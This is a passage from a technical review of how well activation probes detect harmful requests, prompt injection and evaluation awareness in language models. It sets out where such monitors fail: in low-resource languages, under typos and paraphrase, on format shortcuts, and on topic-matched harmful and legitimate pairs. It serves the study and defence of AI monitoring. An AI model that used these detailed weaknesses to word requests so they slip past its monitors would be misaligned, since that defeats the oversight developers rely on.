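| Arabic | medium | 67.7 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 57% |
| Hindi | medium | 72.0 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 41% |
| Telugu | low | 68.6 | 0.998 | 0.791 | 12% |
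| Swahili | low | 61.9 | 0.991 | 0.786 | 11% |
| Amharic | low | 55.5 | 0.977 | 0.561 | 2% |

With easy negatives, the probe ranks prompts almost perfectly in every language. With hard ones, AUROC drops by an average of 0.017 in the high-resource languages, 0.042 in the medium-resource ones and 0.276 in the low-resource ones. The 95% interval for Amharic runs from 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may do no better than chance there. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed nearly the same pattern, with average drops of 0.008, 0.019 and 0.251. The last column suggests that even the medium-resource drops would matter in practice, since a monitor with the Hindi AUROC of 0.931 could miss more than half of the harmful prompts at a strict threshold.

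Balani and Panda misdescribe their hard set in places, calling XSTest's contrast prompts safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues wrote the contrasts as the unsafe prompts, and their code repository labels them that way. The error seems to be only in the wording, because the experiment correctly treats the 200 contrasts as harmful and the other 250 prompts as harmless. Even swapped labels would not have changed the AUROCs, because a probe trained on reversed labels has its direction reversed too and ranks the reversed classes equally well.

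### What nine languages cannot settle

Poor translation could produce the same pattern as poor representation, since a badly translated request may no longer be harmful. Balani and Panda point to Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, which have almost the same chrF translation scores but drops of 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019. They also report that a language's tier still predicts its drop after controlling for chrF, with partial correlations of 0.70 on Qwen and 0.71 on Aya. Their p-values, 0.038 and 0.032, are those of a simple correlation across nine languages. Accounting for the extra degree of freedom used by the control raises them to about 0.056 and 0.049, which is borderline.

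Average translation quality may also be the wrong thing to control for. XSTest's harmless prompts include puns and figures of speech, such as killing time or making someone explode with laughter, and a literal translation can make these strange or threatening. If the translator mistranslates the one or two words that make a contrast prompt unsafe, the correct label may change while chrF hardly changes. Translating back with the same model, as Balani and Panda did, can hide the error completely. Having native speakers relabel the translated prompts would show how often translation changes the correct label.

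Their other candidate explanation is tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens the model uses per English word of the original prompt. Qwen uses 1.07 tokens in Mandarin and 8.19 in Telugu, and splitting words into many fragments might weaken the information that reaches the final token. Fertility correlates with the drop, at 0.59 on Qwen and 0.72 on Aya, but neither fertility nor tier is a significant predictor when the analysis includes both along with chrF. Hindi is also evidence against fertility as the whole explanation, because Qwen uses slightly more tokens per word in Hindi than in Amharic (5.34 against 5.16), yet the drop in Hindi is a sixth as large.

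With three languages in each tier, influences that tend to occur together are hard to separate. Removing Amharic alone weakens the correlation between chrF and the drop from −0.75 to −0.46. Separating the effect of tier from that of fertility would require more low-resource languages with low fertility and more high-resource languages with high fertility.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Where their measurements overlap, the two papers agree that harm scores still do well at ranking harmful prompts above easy negatives, in Swahili and Amharic as in other languages. Aziz and colleagues' data support their conclusion that a complete absence of harm information cannot explain many of the missing refusals. But their data do not show that a monitor could tell a harmful Amharic request from an innocent one that sounds like it, and Balani and Panda's evidence suggests that a monitor fitted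 on English could not.

Balani and Panda never fitted a probe in the target language, so their experiment doesn't establish their further claim that the representation of harm itself degrades. An English probe can fail in Swahili because the distinction is missing from the activations, or because it lies along a different direction. The layer may also matter. The best English layer on Qwen was 13 of 28 for the easy set and 23 for the hard set, and activations for different languages may have less in common that late in the model. Testing the hard set at layer 13 would show how much of the loss comes from using a late layer.

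In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) used a language model to rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones of the same structure and length. They translated both sets into 18 languages and trained separate probes in each language. AUROC was at least 0.85 from early layers onwards in all but the lowest of their four language tiers, where Yoruba and Zulu fell close to chance in late layers. Swahili was among the languages where probes performed well. The three models tested included Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

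This makes it more likely that the English direction fails in Swahili even though the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, a failure that a developer could fix with labelled Swahili examples. The comparison is imperfect because the rewriting replaced violent phrases with kindly ones, leaving a vocabulary clue that XSTest's hard negatives remove. *Minionese* does not cover Telugu or Amharic, so it is unclear whether the same is true of them. Moving the threshold would not be enough in any of the three languages, because no threshold separates harmful from harmless requests well enough at an AUROC of 0.56 or even 0.79.

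### Harm in local terms

So far, changing the language has changed only the words. Speakers of another language also refer to different people, places and grievances. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two changes in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They translated harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations, then rewrote each question as someone in their community might ask it, keeping the harmful intent.

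For each version, Oppong and colleagues measured how much of the English gap between harmful and harmless prompts remained along the English refusal direction. If r(en) is the difference between the English averages and r(L) is the same difference in language L, then

retained share = r(en)·r(L) / r(en)·r(en)

In the three models with tabulated results, the share of the English gap that remained was below 10% in every case except Swahili on Llama, where it was 27%. Some shares were negative, meaning that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. In the earlier invented example, the English averages are 3 apart and the standard deviation is 0.5. If the standard deviation stays the same, retaining 27% of that gap gives an AUROC of 0.88, 10% gives 0.66 and 1% gives 0.52.

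These results are much worse than the easy-negative results above. On Qwen2.5, the retained share for Swahili was about −1%, but Balani and Panda's English probe reached an AUROC of 0.991 in Swahili on a model from the same family. The studies used different prompts and layers, and Balani and Panda's logistic regression can find a usable direction where a difference of averages does not. Oppong and colleagues also note that the models split Amharic into so many fragments that the splitting alone may distort the measurements.

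Local phrasing made less difference than language did. On Qwen2.5 the retained share fell from 1.0% to −2.2% in Hausa and from 8.6% to 6.6% in Twi, but rose from −1.2% to 0.5% in Amharic. The score hardly responded to harm in either version, so local phrasing had little response left to remove. These small changes therefore don't show that a working monitor would cope with local phrasing.

A monitor should ignore a rewrite that keeps the intent, but other local differences change the correct label. A word for an insect may also be an ethnic insult in one country but not in another, and a question about regional separatism may be more dangerous in some places than in others. IndoSafety, one of the outside benchmarks that Aziz and colleagues used, includes risks specific to Indonesia, such as religious and ethnic tensions and claims about the supernatural. Translating an English test set would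 never produce such prompts, and a monitor that gave every prompt the score of its literal English translation would score some of them incorrectly.

A test set for this needs both harmful and harmless prompts with local content. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides one for ten African languages. The team generated scenarios for particular countries, each with two safe and two unsafe prompts, and native speakers checked the scenarios and labelled the prompts. Every prompt also exists in English with the same local setting, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of language. The team tested guard models, which are separate language models that read the text instead of another model's activations. Nearly half scored an F1 of 53% or less in the African languages. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harm, while most of the others flagged too many safe prompts,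 so a developer could not have predicted whether to raise or lower a threshold.

### When a failure to understand looks like safety

A model may also not understand a request in a low-resource language at all. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, asked models to summarise in English the goal of harmful requests. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified 99.2% of the goals when the request was in English, but between 10.0% and 48.4% when it was in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole.

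The same models gave fewer harmful answers in those languages, apparently because they understood less rather than because they were more cautious. In an experiment where models could fetch a web page before answering, the share of harmful answers after a fetch fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in the other languages. Refusals stayed near 25%, while unusable answers rose from an estimated 8.2% to 22.0%. Nawal and colleagues then separated the requests whose goal the model had identified from the rest, excluding requests for copyrighted text. The share of harmful answers stayed about level when the model had identified the goal (67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other languages) and fell from 63.8% to 53.7% when it had not. Azime and colleagues report the same pattern in African languages and call it incidental non-assistance.

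Other ways of counting err in the opposite direction. Aziz and colleagues' automatic judge counts a garbled or irrelevant answer as a failure to refuse, so some of the fall to 43.9% may reflect confused answers rather than harmful ones. Refusal rates can also mislead. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, more than in any other low-resource language, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones.

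A monitor's training labels should be based on the content of the request, as they are in PolyRefuse and XSTest, not on the model's response. If a model cannot understand a harmful request in Igbo, its activations may carry little information about harm, which may be why a monitor never fires in that language. The request is still harmful under the policy, and a stronger model might act on it. Splitting probe scores by comprehension, as Nawal and colleagues did with answers, would let a developer see whether low AUROC in a language comes from the monitor or the underlying model.

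### Mixed languages and borrowed scripts

Many people write Bengali, Hindi or Urdu in Latin letters, or mix English words into another language. A monitor should ignore this variation when the meaning of the request stays the same, but most multilingual test sets contain only full translations in the standard script. There is little evidence on internal monitors. Ifebi and colleagues report that converting languages with other scripts into Latin letters weakens the harm signal in the activations. However, *OMNIGUARD* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on activations that are similar across languages is accurate in low-resource languages and even in ciphers, though its accuracy depends on the model it reads. Its layer is chosen by how closely translations match there, so the choice doesn't depend on which layer works best in English.

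Studies of text classifiers have found different effects from mixing languages. *Going PLACES* (2026) compares prompts that mix languages with versions translated fully into English. ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, flagged 2.13% of the prompts in English but not in their mixed form. It flagged fewer than 10% of the prompts in English, so it missed more than a fifth of those when the languages were mixed. In *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), models classified Urdu in Latin letters and Urdu mixed with English more consistently than Urdu in its usual Nastaliq script. Latin letters may help because the tokens overlap more with English. The study used only one dataset for each kind of writing, and one of those has labels for emotion instead of harm.

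*BanglaShield* (2026) has a cleaner design, with 2,049 Bengali test prompts that each appear in three forms: in Bengali script, in Latin letters, and with words from English, Hindi or Urdu mixed in. All three forms keep the same label, so any difference in a monitor's classification comes from the form of writing. A program made the mixed versions by swapping in individual words, without following the grammar that bilingual speakers use when they switch languages, so a monitor may respond differently to real mixed-language messages.

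## Rewording, typos and request format

A request for bomb-making instructions is just as harmful whether it is a curt command, a polite question or a message full of typing errors. These differences are nuisance variation, and they occur even if every user writes in English. How well a probe handles them depends largely on the wording of its training examples.

### How a probe comes to read form

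Developers usually take harmful and harmless training examples from different collections, so a probe can learn the collections' formats as well as harm. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured how strong such cues are in the harmful and harmless instructions that Arditi and colleagues had used to find refusal directions. A classifier using only the words in each prompt, and not their order, separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.993, and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.799.

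In an example with invented numbers, command format adds 3 to the first coordinate of an activation and harmful content adds 1 to the second. The training set has harmful commands at (3, 1) and harmless ordinary requests at (0, 0). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives w = (3, 1). The dot products with w are 10 for the harmful commands and 0 for the harmless requests, so the threshold halfway between them is 5.

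| Text | Activation | Score | Flagged | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful command | (3, 1) | 10 | yes | yes |
| Harmless ordinary request | (0, 0) | 0 | no | yes |
| Harmless command | (3, 0) | 9 | yes | no |
| Harmful ordinary request | (0, 1) | 1 | no | no |

The activations here represent harm, and a probe with w = (0, 1) would classify all four cases correctly. But the training set contains no harmless commands and no harmful ordinary requests, so nothing in it favours that probe over the flawed one.

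### Keeping the sentence and removing the harm

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025; not the PolyRefuse team) argue that probes for harmful requests have this fault. They trained simple classifiers on the final-layer activation at the last token in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections.

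They then trained Naive Bayes classifiers on the same text. Naive Bayes, which needs no language model, counts how often each word or short run of words (an n-gram) occurs in each class, and classifies a new text by combining those frequencies as if they were independent. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Word counts are therefore enough to pass the test, so a probe's high score doesn't show what it has learned. The probes may still rely on something other than word counts, since two classifiers can both score near 100% for different reasons.

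A more informative comparison uses prompts whose vocabulary does not reveal the label. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on XSTest, where alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts, and tested them on types of prompt absent from training. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On a second set, drawn from other collections, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes had evidently learned something beyond vocabulary, but they also responded to the appearance of harm.

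The central experiment in *False Sense of Security* removes the harm from prompts but keeps their grammar. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace dangerous words with harmless ones, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes' accuracy fell from about 99% on the original test data to between 8% and 37% on the cleaned prompts. Since these prompts are all harmless, the probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of them.

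GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, keeping their harmless meaning. The table shows false-alarm rates, calculated from the reported accuracies, for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set.

| Model | Source of prompts | False alarms, cleaned | False alarms, cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
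| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

This is strong evidence that phrasing caused most of the false alarms, because the paraphrases changed the phrasing and left the content harmless. Vocabulary also caused some. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, though other studies report quite different rates.

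### Whether the probes ignore content

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns rather than harmfulness, but the cleaned prompts support a narrower conclusion. In the invented example, a harmful command scores 10 and its cleaned version scores 9. The monitor flags both because the threshold is 5, even though content affects the score and the harmful command correctly ranks higher.

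A rough calculation suggests that the real probes also responded to content. If they flagged 99% of the original harmful prompts, and scores for the original and cleaned prompts follow bell curves of equal width, then false-alarm rates of 63% and 92% on the cleaned prompts correspond to AUROCs of about 0.92 and 0.74. These values are too low for a useful monitor but well above chance. Reporting the AUROC directly would have shown how well the probes separated the two groups without these assumptions.

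The experiment also doesn't test harmful content in an ordinary format, one of the four combinations in the example. GPT-4o paraphrased only the cleaned prompts, so the results show how format causes false alarms but not how often rewording a harmful request would get it past the probe.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then applied them to three collections not used in training. Across seven models, the probes passed 79% to 95% of harmless prompts from Dolly but flagged only 0% to 31% of harmful prompts from HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% from AdvBench.

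Each of these collections contains only one class, so accuracy on it is either the detection rate or one minus the false-alarm rate at the old threshold. These rates only bound the AUROC. With detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, AUROC is at least d(1 − f), as shown earlier, and at most 1 − (1 − d)f, because a harmful prompt below the threshold and a harmless one above it are in the wrong order. In the worst case, a probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged none of HarmBench and 10.2% of Dolly, so its AUROC could be anything from 0 to 0.90.

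Even so, a misplaced threshold is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Among probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions, six of seven flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that implies an AUROC below 0.5, and no new threshold would repair it. (With BeaverTailsEval, HarmBench had the higher rate in four of seven models.)

Request format may also explain these misses. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas Alpaca and AdvBench consist mainly of instructions. A probe that had learned to associate questions with harm would miss AdvBench's harmful instructions, and a probe trained on harmful instructions would flag harmless ones. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Doing so would require harmful questions and instructions with matching content.

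When asked directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. Unlike the probes, the models had not learned these collections' styles from labelled examples. But the test omitted the cleaned prompts, so it does not show how well the models themselves would have distinguished a bomb request from its harmless copy.

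### Typing errors and the reading position

Typing errors change very little of a prompt, but they can move many harmful prompts below a strict threshold. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the user's message, using about 168,000 prompts from 29 datasets. They added ordinary errors to the test prompts, such as a neighbouring key pressed in the last word or a full stop in place of a question mark. The errors averaged 3.3 characters per message.

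AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but detection at 1% false alarms fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Resetting the threshold could not recover the original performance. A language model judge classified the user's intent as preserved in 94.6% of pairs with errors of the kinds studied, so changed meaning probably explains only part of the loss.

The effect of a typo depends on its position. A single typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average, but about ten tokens later the effect was below 15% of its original size. A probe that reads only the last token is therefore most affected by errors near the end of a message. Replacing a final question mark with a slash rotated the activation at the reading position by 26.4°. For comparison, activations for two different prompts were 34.6° apart on average.

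Training the probe on text with typos left a loss of 3.7 percentage points in detection. David and colleagues cut the loss to 0.6 points by appending a short fixed text after the user's message and reading the activation at its end. The added text goes into a temporary copy of the model's stored computations, so the answer the user gets doesn't change. Averaging over the last 16 tokens left a loss of 0.9 points.

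Averaging helps less when errors occur throughout a message. With a typo in every second word, the 16-token average lost 4.5 points. A small neural network that combined all the tokens lost 16.8 points, although it lost only 0.3 when the errors were near the end, so a developer needs to test both patterns. These results don't cover an attacker who knows about the monitor and searches for wording that lowers its score.

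### When a new probe fails as well

The probes so far were trained on one kind of text and tested on another, which shows only whether an existing probe still works. Training a new probe on the altered text tests whether a probe can still separate the classes. If the new probe also does badly on altered text it wasn't trained on, the cause cannot be a mismatch between training and test wording.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, did this for truth rather than harm, with more than 2,000 probes on ten models. They took true and false statements and added typos or stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated them, or translated them into French and Spanish. For each version they trained new linear and neural-network probes. They also measured how unusual the text was to the model by its perplexity:

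perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

Here P is the probability the model assigned to each of the N tokens, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, perplexity would be 10.

On simple factual statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as typos, punctuation and unusual word order raised perplexity. The decline was just as steep when Haller and colleagues kept only exam questions that the model had answered correctly. Translation lowered AUROC more than its effect on perplexity would predict, so perplexity is an incomplete measure of which changes degrade the probes.

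The size of the decline varied greatly between models. On the simple statements, the slope for neural-network probes was −0.07 in Gemma-3 4B, −0.43 in Llama 3.1 8B and −1.53 in Llama 3.1 70B. The scale of these slopes is unclear, because a fully standardised slope with one predictor cannot be below −1. Linear probes on Gemma-3 4B had a slope of 0.00 on all four datasets. They could have been robust, or they could have never worked, since a probe that performs at chance has no performance to lose.

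These drops in AUROC may also overstate how much information the activations lost. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, so the distinction between true and false statements might have survived at another layer. They also read activations only at the final token, where *Latent Undertow* found that nearby errors do the most damage. A random character edit can also change a name or a date, which may make a statement's truth unclear to a person too.

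Negation needs separate treatment because adding "not" to a true statement makes it false, so a truth monitor should reverse its output. New probes trained on the negated statements with the correct labels did as well as before. The activations therefore still distinguished true from false, but this result doesn't show whether a probe trained only on the original statements would classify the negated ones correctly.

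Haller and colleagues did not test natural paraphrases, which they considered hard to generate reliably. Their results are therefore better evidence about damaged or unusual text than about fluent rewordings of the same request.

### What varied training repairs

If format predicts the label only because of how the training set was assembled, the obvious remedy is to include every combination of format and label. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tried this with probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. A probe trained to distinguish exam questions from casual chat classified 94.5% of chat requests as tests once they had been rewritten as exam questions. A formal tone alone had almost no effect. Training with both formats in both classes reduced the error rate to 7.2%.

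Part of that improvement may come from a new shortcut. In the balanced training set, every deployment example came from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, and every test example came from elsewhere. Balancing one feature does not remove other differences between the classes, so a probe could have learned to recognise ShareGPT's subject matter.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, used more closely matched examples. Their probes are meant to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. Each look-alike keeps the attack's layout but replaces the attacker's request with a harmless notice. Across six models, a probe trained on the usual data flagged a median of 95% of look-alikes. The same type of probe flagged 11% after training that included look-alikes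 and copies of the conversations without the injection. For a filter that read only the text, the rate fell from 81% to 4%, which confirms that the fault lay in the training data and not just in the activations.

The repair carried over only partly to unfamiliar formats. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack layouts, the improved probe still flagged 49% of them, down from 92%. In applications absent from training, it ranked attacks written as plain text better than the standard probe did (AUROC 0.85 against 0.78). But at the default threshold it caught only 58% of these attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe, because its scores were lower overall. So even when matched examples improve a probe's ranking, its threshold may need to be reset.

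Training on many different collections also helps, within limits. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained each probe on 16 of 17 datasets and tested it on the one left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, these probes caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. In *False Sense of Security*, probes on the same model trained with one harmful collection caught 15% and 42% of AdvBench. Across four models, Fomin's AUROC over all the left-out datasets was 0.83 to 0.92, against more than 0.99 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. Some of that gap may come from shifts in scores between probes rather than poor ranking within datasets, because the calculation pools scores from 17 different probes.

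Removing shortcuts after the fact was less successful. A classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from Llama's activations 89% of the time, but removing the directions that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points. None of seven standard remedies gained more than 0.7 points. Deleting 14 features that looked like shortcuts also hardly changed AUROC, so Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

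Adding new wordings helps more than adding examples in the old wording. Noël built directions for whether a model is being tested from 36 pairs of wordings, keeping the task text the same. Directions from the same wording and different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had a cosine of only 0.37. If each direction is a shared part plus an independent part specific to its wording, a single direction has a cosine of about 0.61 with the shared part, and the average of ten directions from different wordings has one of about 0.93. The shared part might still contain surface features common to all ten wordings.

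Developers can also standardise the end of the text that the probe reads. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended an instruction to classify the user's message as malicious or benign, then read the activation at the end of the instruction. On datasets the probe was not trained on, this raised AUROC by an average of 3.8 points in Llama, 3.2 in Gemma and 0.6 in Qwen, where AUROC was already high. Asking for a classification as "A" or "B", without explaining either label, worked almost as well in Llama and Gemma. Naming the real classes mainly improved detection at a 1% false-alarm rate.

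## Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

A security analyst handling a break-in may ask a chatbot how a piece of malware spreads so they can stop it. An attacker may ask for help adapting the same malware and releasing it on another network. The two requests share most of their technical vocabulary, but a monitor should flag only the attacker's.

A monitor for harmful requests therefore has to apply the same standard to every topic and, within each topic, respond to what the user wants done. A change of topic alone should not affect its output. A probe trained on AdvBench against Alpaca has little chance to learn this, because harmful acts and dangerous topics nearly always occur together in that data.

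### What matched pairs reveal

Schwarz tested probes on 450 matched pairs of requests, one harmful and one legitimate, on the same topic and in similar form. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair by hand. A request counted as harmful if fulfilling it would materially help someone do harm, so alarming words alone were not enough. The main results come from 70 of the pairs, and the other 380 serve as a check.

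For each of five models, Schwarz computed a difference-of-averages direction from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. Schwarz used another 100 of each to choose the layer and the threshold, then kept the direction and threshold fixed. In the table, the broad test compares 320 new AdvBench prompts with XSTest's 250 harmless ones, and the other columns cover the 70 pairs.

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs in the right order | Harmful flagged | Legitimate flagged |
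|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 83% | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 93% | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 93% | 94% | 69% |

The probes caught nearly all the harmful requests, but only by flagging most of the legitimate ones too. The 70 pairs fall into ten categories of seven, and in four of the five models the probe flagged every legitimate request in at least one category. On the other 380 pairs, the probes flagged 84% to 100% of the harmful requests and 47% to 100% of the legitimate ones. The Llama and smaller Qwen models had been altered to stop them refusing, but the unaltered models showed the same pattern.

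Changing the threshold would not make these probes accurate. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still 23% to 33%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of the legitimate requests would catch 6% to 21% of the harmful ones.

Schwarz calls this combination of strong broad ranking and poor decisions within a topic the Entanglement Wall. He set statistical criteria for it in advance, and three of the five probes met them. The two Qwen probes did not, because their confidence intervals included smaller losses than the criteria required.

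### Pairs in order, but no common threshold

A probe can put 93% of pairs in the right order and still be useless as a filter. An example with invented scores shows how this happens.

| Topic | Harmful request | Legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 9 | 8 |
| Explosives | 7 | 6 |
| Fraud | 5 | 4 |
| Burglary | 3 | 2 |

The harmful request scores higher in every pair. But a monitor scores each request without its partner and compares the score with a single threshold. A threshold of 2.5 catches all four harmful requests but also flags three of the four legitimate ones. A threshold of 8.5 flags no legitimate requests but catches only the malware attack. No threshold brings the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates below 37.5%, and AUROC is 0.625. If everyday requests such as recipes score about 0, however, the same probe separates them perfectly from the harmful requests,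 as in the broad test.

Each score in the example is the sum of a part t for the topic and a part a for the act. The topic part cancels when one compares two requests on the same topic, but not when one compares requests on different topics. If both parts follow bell curves, with standard deviations σₜ and σₐ, and harmful requests score higher by Δ on average, then

pair ranking = Φ(Δ / √(2σₐ²))

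AUROC = Φ(Δ / √(2(σₜ² + σₐ²)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Applied to Schwarz's figures, these formulas attribute between 46% (Qwen 2.5 32B) and 69% (Llama) of the variance within each class to whatever the two requests in a pair have in common. These are rough estimates, since they rest on 70 pairs. A shuffling test points the same way. When Schwarz compared each harmful request with a random legitimate one from the same category instead of its own partner, the share in the right order fell by between 5 and 13 percentage points, depending on the model.

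The requests in each pair of the main set share a topic, but they are also all 20 to 38 words long, much longer than a typical XSTest question. The probe takes the largest value of each activation across the tokens, and that value can rise but not fall as a text gets longer. Length could therefore shift the scores of both requests regardless of topic. Scoring everyday requests of the same length would show how much of the shift is due to topic.

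### Whether the activations hold the distinction

Schwarz also trained logistic regression, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and a small neural network on the same activations from AdvBench and Alpaca prompts. All three made the opposite error, catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests while flagging at most 21% of the legitimate ones. Logistic regression ranked requests better than the difference of averages did, but its AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.89 were still far below its nearly perfect score on the broad test.

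Training on matched pairs gave much better results. In the three models where Schwarz tried it, classifiers trained on some of the 70 pairs and tested on the others reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995. Without refitting, they reached 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of 120 and 217 pairs. The new labels may not account for the whole gain, because these classifiers also read the last token of the request instead of the maximum over all tokens, and mostly used different layers. Even with AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995, a threshold with 1% false alarms would catch only about 72% to 91% of the harmful requests, again assuming that the scores for harmful and legitimate requests follow bell curves of equal width.

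A whitened difference of averages did nearly as well without training on any of the matched pairs. Like the probes of Sadeghi and Becker, it discounts dimensions that vary a lot within each class, which are likely to include topic differences when both classes cover many topics. Schwarz fitted it on about 3,000 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. It scored the harmful request above the legitimate one in all 70 pairs and reached AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974. With a threshold set on separate requests from the same categories, it caught 94% to 97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and flagged 16% to 26% of the legitimate ones. On the other pairs, it caught 81% to 91% of the harmful requests and flagged 5% to 14% of the legitimate ones.

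These rates may slightly overstate how well the method works, because Schwarz picked it for this test after seeing how well it ranked the pairs. The training data, reading position and prompt format changed along with the method, so whitening may not be the only cause of the improvement.

Models can often tell the two requests apart when asked. Schwarz showed Qwen 2.5 32B both requests from each of 151 pairs, once in each order, and asked which would be more harmful to fulfil. It answered correctly 97.7% of the time, while the probe ordered 87% of the same pairs correctly. The model's task was easier than a monitor's because its prompt contained both requests, but its answers are further evidence that it represents more of the distinction than the original probe detects.

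### Taking topic out of the direction

Subtracting the average Alpaca activation from the average AdvBench activation gives a direction that contains the difference in topics as well as the difference in acts. Matched training data pairs every harmful example with a legitimate one on the same topic, so the subtraction cancels topic and the direction reflects the acts. Language cancels in the same way when both averages come from one language.

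In a comparable medical case, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *CG-Probes*, used probes to rate queries from cancer patients for medical urgency, psychological urgency and topic sensitivity. The probes read text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes for whole texts, usually for search. For the two kinds of urgency, they subtracted a calm query from an urgent one on the same topic where they could, and otherwise mostly subtracted the average calm query on that topic. They had no such pairs for topic sensitivity, and in 82% of cases they subtracted the average of all the least sensitive queries.

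Topic then explained 12% of the variance in medical urgency scores, 22% in psychological urgency scores and 81% in sensitivity scores. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because sensitivity is by definition a property of the topic. But the sensitivity probe also agreed least with oncologists, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.65 and 0.81 for the urgency probes. Řeháček and colleagues concluded that it had mostly learned to tell clinical queries from administrative ones.

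Even if topic is cancelled from the direction w, it still affects the scores unless w is at right angles to the directions in which topics differ. The same is true of a shift caused by language. A difference of averages may not be at right angles to those directions, even when the pairs are perfectly matched. Whitening, or logistic regression on matched pairs that cover many topics, can bring w closer to a right angle.

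### How much of this the words give away

Text-only classifiers failed and recovered much as the probes did. Schwarz trained two on the AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, one using words and the other short runs of characters. They had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test but only 0.535 and 0.567 on the 70 pairs. When trained on matched pairs, they reached about 0.955, and a classifier using text embeddings reached 0.908. The broad training data is therefore a large part of the problem, because classifiers that don't use activations also fail when trained on it.

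The recovery of the text-only classifiers also makes the high AUROCs of the matched-label probes less impressive. If a classifier using only word counts reaches 0.955, the harmful and legitimate requests must differ systematically in vocabulary, perhaps because the language models that drafted them used certain phrases more often for legitimate work. In a separate analysis, adding an activation score to a text-only classifier lowered AUROC by 0.002 to 0.005. This is hard to reconcile with the best activation classifiers' AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995, unless the added score came from a weaker classifier.

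The pairs were also less alike than intended. A language model that checked them without seeing Schwarz's labels agreed with 94% of the labels. It judged the topic to be the same in 93% of pairs, but the form of the request to be the same in only 72%. Schwarz has withheld the requests because some contain dangerous instructions, so outsiders cannot check which words reveal the labels.

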